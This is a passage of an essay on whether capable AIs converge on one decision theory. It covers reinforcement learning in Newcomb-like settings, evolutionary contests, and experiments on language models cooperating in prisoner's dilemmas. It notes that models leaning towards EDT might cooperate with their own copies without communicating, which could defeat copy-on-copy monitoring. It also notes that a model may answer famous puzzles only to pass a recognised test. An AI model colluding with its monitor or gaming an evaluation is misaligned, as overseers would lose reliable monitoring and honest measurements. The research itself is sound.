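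Oesterheld writes that supporters of acausal reasoning, which considers non-causal connections as well as causal ones, have not yet settled on a formal theory that someone could implement in an AI. He still finds it plausible that AIs will reason this way, because others can read and copy their source code. He also suggests that the choices of humans and AIs may correlate much less than the choices of evolved minds do with each other. Two updateless AIs might therefore both cooperate with their copies but disagree about whether to cooperate with us.

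### Whether decision theories are more like values or beliefs

If intelligent agents can differ in all these ways, we might expect decision theories to vary among them as values do. AI safety researchers debated this in an online discussion about the early Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People there thought they needed to solve decision theory before anyone built a superintelligent AI. But they also expected such an AI to improve itself by replacing its flawed parts, so someone asked why it wouldn't replace a flawed decision theory too.

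Yudkowsky had already given one answer in 2018. He said that decision theory has several fixed points, which are theories an agent would settle on and keep. A CDT agent arrives at Son-of-CDT, not FDT. He concluded that self-improvement may not give an AI everything we would want it to have, just as it may not give it the goals we would want.

One participant in the discussion went further, suggesting that decision theory is probably more like values than like empirical beliefs. On this view, we have no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent beings to arrive at the same decision theory, and CDT and EDT agents would turn themselves into different kinds of agents. The participant added that developers might be able to build AIs that are "decision-theoretically corrigible". Such an AI would avoid acts that make sense only under decision theories that humans might reject after reflection,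 and would help humans work out which theory they accept.

Another participant thought this extremely unlikely, and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. The answer was that CDT agents would modify themselves to cooperate with some copies, but not with one too distant for any signal to reach.

The participant who expected convergence accepted that it would be incomplete, and compared decision theories to priors. Suppose three people watch someone toss a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and they start with probabilities of 50%, 1% and 0% that it is two-headed. After ten heads in a row, the first is 99.9% sure that it is and the second is 91% sure, but the third still gives it no chance. Only the first two belong to a class whose members converge. Decision theories might form similar classes, and perhaps all the minds that actually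 come to exist will fall into one of them. The participant offered this as a guess about a subject that few people have studied.

The comparison with coin-watchers fits self-modification quite well, since agents that start with CDT, EDT or FDT come to agree about predictors who scan them after they rewrite themselves, but not about predictors who scanned them before. But the coin-watchers converge because they agree about how likely ten heads are under each hypothesis, and agents with different decision theories share nothing quite like that. When a two-boxer leaves with $1,000, an EDT agent takes this as evidence of a bad choice, while a CDT agent concludes only that the predictor left the box empty.

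The participant also questioned the orthogonality thesis for goals. Humans, and probably the AIs we build, start with only a partial idea of what they value and must reason a lot to turn it into definite preferences. Their decision theories and ways of forming beliefs guide this reasoning, so if those converge, values might partly converge too. This would make decision theories and values more alike, but only by weakening the orthogonality thesis for goals.

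Experts have long disagreed about Newcomb's problem, which is also some evidence that intelligence does not lead to one answer. Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that he reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors then rejected it. But people rarely face accurate predictors and cannot rewrite themselves, so they have much less reason to converge than an AI in a world full of copies.

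### Whether there is one correct theory to discover

The disagreement might be temporary. Some researchers who have worked on these questions say they saw the strange and inconsistent behaviour that CDT and EDT recommend as a sign of large gaps in our understanding of decision-making. They say their main worry was never that someone would build CDT into an AI. On their view, FDT may be a step forward, and a better theory might follow.

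Updateless theories have also revealed new puzzles, including one about selfish goals. Suppose a selfish agent knows that someone is about to copy her, and that one copy, chosen at random, will be able to pay $10 to give the other $100. Before the copying, she thinks she is equally likely to become either copy, so she wants the chosen copy to pay. Afterwards, that copy knows which one she is and would rather keep the $10. The agent's goals therefore give her a reason to rewrite herself so that the chosen copy will pay, even though she has learned nothing surprising. Updateless theories avoid this by having the agent value whole histories of the world instead of what happens to "me", so they restrict an agent's goals as well as how she chooses.

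A new theory could fill some of these gaps, but it could not satisfy every condition that people want to impose. Two conditions that both sound reasonable conflict in Parfit's hitchhiker. The first is that an agent should never choose an act that it knows will leave it worse off than another act it could choose. The second is that a theory should never give its followers reason to wish beforehand that they will disobey it. An agent who has reached town makes herself $1,000 poorer by paying the driver, which violates the first condition. If her theory requires her not to pay, she had reason in the desert to wish that she would disobey it, which violates the second. She must either pay or not pay, so no theory, existing or new, can meet both conditions.

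The situation resembles Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. A future theory could still be correct if one of the two conditions is mistaken, but we would need an argument for rejecting that condition.

That argument needs more than the claim that one theory wins more. Clifton and DiGiovanni argue that every way of making "winning" precise either permits a very wide range of theories or relies on further assumptions. For example, when a blackmailer offers good news about a scandal, they regard the seemingly obvious judgment that an agent wins by refusing to pay as an intuition about the case, not an objective measure of performance. They think we need other principles, which we accept because they seem right on reflection. A commenter objected that nobody claims every decision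 can be settled by avoiding dominated strategies, meaning those certain to be worse than some alternative. That is fair, but Clifton and DiGiovanni's argument still applies to anyone who thinks that passing the three tests would single out one theory.

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* denies that there is any well-defined fact about which decision theory is better. On this view, no discovery would settle the question. A more moderate position is that the two sides are answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* traces much of their disagreement to the role of commitment. It also quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks the disagreement is partly about which questions are interesting and how to use words such as "right". If so, the best theory for deciding what an agent should do now might differ from the best theory for deciding what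 kind of agent to build.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long worked on decision theory, thinks an AI should ideally choose its decision theory by doing good philosophy, rather than by using its current theory to pick a replacement, which is how a CDT agent ends up as Son-of-CDT. Philosophers can consider an argument against CDT without first asking whether accepting it would have good causal effects, and an AI might be able to do the same. In 2019, he suggested that any theory people devise may have flaws that other agents could exploit, so it would be better to spend superhuman amounts of computation on finding those flaws than on following the theory.

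He also sees a serious risk that an AI would do this philosophy badly. He worries less that it would choose CDT or Son-of-CDT than that it would make a subtler mistake, such as spending too long simulating another agent before bargaining with it. The other agent would then have an incentive to commit to accepting only a deal that favoured itself, since it could expect the AI to discover the commitment and give in. In Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Wei Dai discusses whether advanced AIs will inevitably be much better at coding, mathematics and science than at philosophy and strategy. Such an AI could be extremely capable and still have a poor decision theory.

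In 2012, Yudkowsky was sceptical of any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its designers could not solve themselves. He thought philosophical problems are hard because we don't know what procedure would produce the right answer, and that if we did, we could probably find the answer with fairly little computing power. On that view, designers who leave decision theory to an AI still have to decide what counts as good philosophical reasoning, and a mistake there could lead the AI to the wrong theory however intelligent it was.

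## Whether training and selection favour one decision theory

Training rewards some choices and discourages others, so an AI may come to favour one decision theory even if its developers never chose one. Many combinations of decision theory and intelligence could therefore be possible while ordinary training produces only a few.

### What a learner settles on when someone predicts it

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the reward from each action, usually take the action with the highest estimate, and revise their estimates as rewards come in. The rewards depend partly on a prediction of the learner's policy, meaning its probability of taking each action.

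In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the policy but not which action the learner will happen to take. Let p be the probability that the learner takes one box. Taking one box pays 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing. Taking both pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. The average rewards are:

One box: 10p

Two boxes: 15p + 5(1 − p) = 10p + 5

A learner that takes one box 90% of the time earns an average of 9 when it takes one box and 14 when it takes both, so it starts taking both more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often and both averages fall, but taking both boxes still earns 5 more. The learner ends up always taking both, as CDT recommends, even though it has no concept of causation. It then earns 5 each time, although it would earn 10 by always taking one.

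Bell and colleagues prove a more general result. If such a learner keeps exploring, develops accurate estimates and settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, which rules out one-boxing here. A learner that stops exploring early enough can keep taking one box, because it never learns that taking both pays more.

The result changes if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the learner cannot randomise unpredictably. With the usual prizes and 99% accuracy, taking one box earns far more on average, so the same kind of learner learns to take one box. In *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), simple learners facing versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the actions with the highest expected utility. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on learners that estimate the value of whole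 policies instead of single actions. These learners settle on the policy that EDT recommends.

So reinforcement learning favours CDT when the learner evaluates single actions and others respond to its policy, but not in general. Bell and colleagues consider this the more realistic case for AI, since a program can randomise its actions while anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities. They give the example of a self-driving car that randomly chooses whether to drive carefully or aggressively each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so careful driving looks better. But if these cars always drive carefully, other drivers may start cutting them off once they learn this.

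Some learners may never settle on a policy. Suppose a learner plays rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who chooses each move with the same probability as the learner does. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The learner could avoid every loss by always playing rock, because the opponent would always play rock too. But paper beats an opponent who always plays rock, so the learner moves towards paper, and later towards scissors. Bell and colleagues found that two common types of learner kept changing in this way in experiments. They suspect that neither type would ever settle, but they have not proved it.

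Oesterheld (2019) finds that when an agent tries to maximise its score from an overseer, both its own decision theory and the overseer's guide its behaviour. Suppose an overseer scores choices in Newcomb's problem without looking inside the opaque box. If she calculates expected utility as CDT does, taking both boxes always scores $1,000 higher than taking one. An agent that wants a high score will then take both, even if it would otherwise reason as EDT does.

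Bell and colleagues studied simple learners, mostly ones that store their estimates in a table. They did not study methods that adjust a policy directly, which developers commonly use to train language models.

### Competition between decision theories

Selection can also act on whole agents, by letting the successful ones multiply. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) has FDT agents compete with followers of other theories in a simulated evolutionary environment. Topper argues that FDT does well in classical game theory problems as well as Newcomb-like ones, and that we should adopt whichever theory best maximises expected utility.

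How well FDT does in a contest of this kind depends heavily on what the agents know about each other. Suppose agents meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A fraction f of the agents follow FDT, and the rest follow CDT and always defect. Agents with more points leave more offspring.

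If agents can recognise each other's theory, FDT agents cooperate among themselves and defect against CDT agents. When FDT agents make up a share f of the population, they average 2f + (1 − f) = 1 + f points, while CDT agents average 1. FDT therefore spreads from any starting share.

If agents cannot recognise each other, an FDT agent has to treat everyone alike. She knows that the other FDT agents will choose as she does, so cooperating is worth 2f and defecting is worth 1, where f is the share of the population that follows FDT. She therefore cooperates as long as f is more than half. CDT agents always defect, so they average 3f + (1 − f) = 1 + 2f. When 80% of agents follow FDT, for example, FDT agents average 1.6 points and CDT agents 2.6. CDT spreads until it makes up half the population. The FDT agents then start defecting too, and everyone gets 1.

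The same game can therefore favour either theory. It would not separate FDT from EDT, since EDT agents would make the same choices if they replaced the FDT agents. To separate them, a designer could add cases like Topper's, in which a gene makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Topper says EDT agents would give up smoking for no benefit, though many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends this. The winner of such a contest depends partly on which problems the designer includes and how often they come up.

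### Language models told that they are similar

Language models learn from human writing before developers train them with rewards, so simple learners and simulated evolution are not close guides to their behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. They instructed each model to maximise its own points and told it that the other player's way of making decisions was, for example, 60% similar to its own. They collected ten responses from each model at every level of similarity from 0% to 100%.

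With no mention of similarity, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected essentially every time. The table shows the results as the stated similarity rose.

| Model | Effect of rising similarity |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switched sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Switched more gradually |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Also went from always defecting to always cooperating |
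| GPT 5.4 mini | Always defected, even at 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both choices at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

The six models that switched all reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% similarity. Their written reasoning often treated the similarity score s as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and assumed that the other player would otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2s and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when s is above 50%. If the other player would otherwise make the opposite choice, rather than always defect, defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s), and the threshold rises to 75%.

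Kundu and colleagues also raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 and then 10 points, which lowers the first threshold to 20% and then 10%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma began cooperating nearly all the time once similarity reached somewhere between 10% and 30%. This suggests they were weighing the payoffs and not just responding to a friendly word. They seldom mentioned the other player's welfare in their reasoning, which makes it less likely that they were CDT followers who cared about that player.

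Other results fit less well with the idea that each model follows a fixed decision theory. At 80% similarity, Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes defected because defecting is better whatever the other player does, and sometimes calculated that cooperating was worth 1.6 points and defecting 1.4. When the instructions gave the players' difference instead of their similarity ("20% different" rather than "80% similar"), Claude Haiku always defected, and Gemma cooperated only when the difference was zero. In a public goods game with three players, Gemini was the only one of five models that still cooperated at high rates.

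### Where the similarity score comes from

In a second set of experiments, Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from a particular test. The ten possible tests included moral dilemmas, personality questions, expert knowledge, and questions about Newcomb-like problems. For the Newcomb-like questions, the score was the percentage of questions on which two models gave the same answer. As a control, they said that some scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls.

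The source of the similarity score made little difference. Gemini and Claude Haiku cooperated even when the score came from coin tosses. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly identified such a score as meaningless, but when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Matching coin tosses are no evidence that another player will choose as you do, so under EDT they are no reason to cooperate. A model that cooperates when told it is similar to another player may be responding to the label rather than following EDT.

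Kundu and colleagues then had five of the models play each other using real scores. Mutual defection gives 1 point and mutual cooperation gives 2. The models averaged 1.43 points when the scores were based on agreement about Newcomb-like questions, 1.73 with moral questions, 1.71 with personality questions and 1.02 with expert knowledge. The Newcomb-like questions bear more directly on how a model would play this game than personality questions do, yet they led to less cooperation.

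The models could also judge their similarity themselves by reading each other's answers and reasoning. They tended to find one another very similar, even on the expert questions, where their answers differed a great deal. This raised the average on those questions from 1.02 points to 1.62.

Kundu and colleagues mention several related experiments. In 2025, Long and Teplica found that models changed how much they contributed to a shared pool when told they were playing against their own model, not just another AI. In 2026, Za, Panos and Cuheln found that cooperation depended more on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did than on whether they were the same model. A model may therefore cooperate less with an exact copy of itself than with a different model that seems to think the same way.

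We can learn little from the similarity experiments about whether stronger models choose differently. Kundu and colleagues picked models partly for their similar cost and did not compare weaker and stronger models from the same developer. They did vary how much Gemini reasoned before answering. With high effort, it switched sharply at about 50% similarity, in line with the calculation, whereas it switched more gradually with low effort.

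### Knowing a theory, endorsing it and acting on it

A model can know what EDT recommends without agreeing with it, and can say it agrees without acting accordingly when something is at stake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 separates knowledge from agreement, using the same collection of Newcomb-like questions. Some of the questions have a correct answer, such as what CDT would recommend in a given case. Others are about what the agent should do when CDT and EDT recommend different actions.

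Oesterheld and others had earlier found that models that answered more questions correctly also tended to agree more with EDT. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own recent models, and found that both accuracy and agreement with EDT rose when a model spent more effort on each question.

However, EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of these questions, so the trend might be towards FDT. Anthropic looked at 102 responses in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or one of its relatives would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT gave the same answer as EDT, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT gave the same answer as CDT, not EDT, and it chose FDT's answer in 10. Anthropic had no expert labels to check whether the model was right about what FDT recommends.

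*Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a LessWrong essay about an earlier Anthropic model, reports that Yudkowsky suggested detecting FDT indirectly, by looking for a model that gives EDT's answer in Newcomb's problem and CDT's answer in the smoking case. But a commenter who had run the questions on Opus 4.7 found 17 relevant ones on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. The commenter thought that EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of these, which would mean that the model was departing from FDT there as well.

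The commenter had left out another 16 questions as poor measures of a model's preference. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will produce an agent that acts more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no every time, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT could easily answer the same way.

Models may also recognise the questions. Mythos 5 refused to pay when given the demand for $100 million that exploits EDT agents. In its reasoning, it named the problem, recalled that Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusing, and noted that "no" was the expected answer. It may have refused because it agreed with them or because it was trying to pass a test.

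None of these experiments shows how a model would act if the result mattered to it. Kundu and colleagues observed models' choices, but the points were worth nothing outside the game. A better test would give a model a real task in which helping a copy used up resources the model needed, and would not resemble a famous puzzle. Anthropic has a practical reason to care about the result, because models inclined towards EDT might cooperate with their copies without communicating, which could make it unsafe to use one copy to monitor another.

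### What a correlation with capability would prove

More capable models could agree with EDT more often even if all models had the same views. Suppose every model gives EDT's answer on 80% of the questions it understands and guesses between two answers on the rest. A model that understands 40% of the questions agrees with EDT on 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62% of them. One that understands 90% agrees on 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare models only on questions that all of them understand.

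Even a real change in preference might come from the models' training text, which overlaps between models and includes many arguments for one-boxing and for FDT. Anthropic's results on effort avoid part of this problem because they compare each model with itself. But a model that thinks for longer may simply recall more of the literature.

If the correlation survived these checks, it would be evidence that current development methods tend to produce capable agents that reject CDT. That matters for the practical version of the thesis but hardly affects the claim about possibility, which a single capable CDT agent would establish. A model that knows exactly what CDT recommends already has most of what it needs to follow CDT. The system card also mentions an argument by Mallen that reinforcement learning may push models towards CDT, because it selects actions that cause high rewards. More reinforcement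 learning could therefore weaken or reverse the trend.

Developers could test the practical claim more directly by training models of different capability levels to follow CDT. If the more capable models kept returning to EDT or FDT, or became worse at ordinary tasks, that would be evidence that capability and CDT are hard to combine. If they followed CDT and remained just as capable, the correlation would probably come from how developers now train their models.
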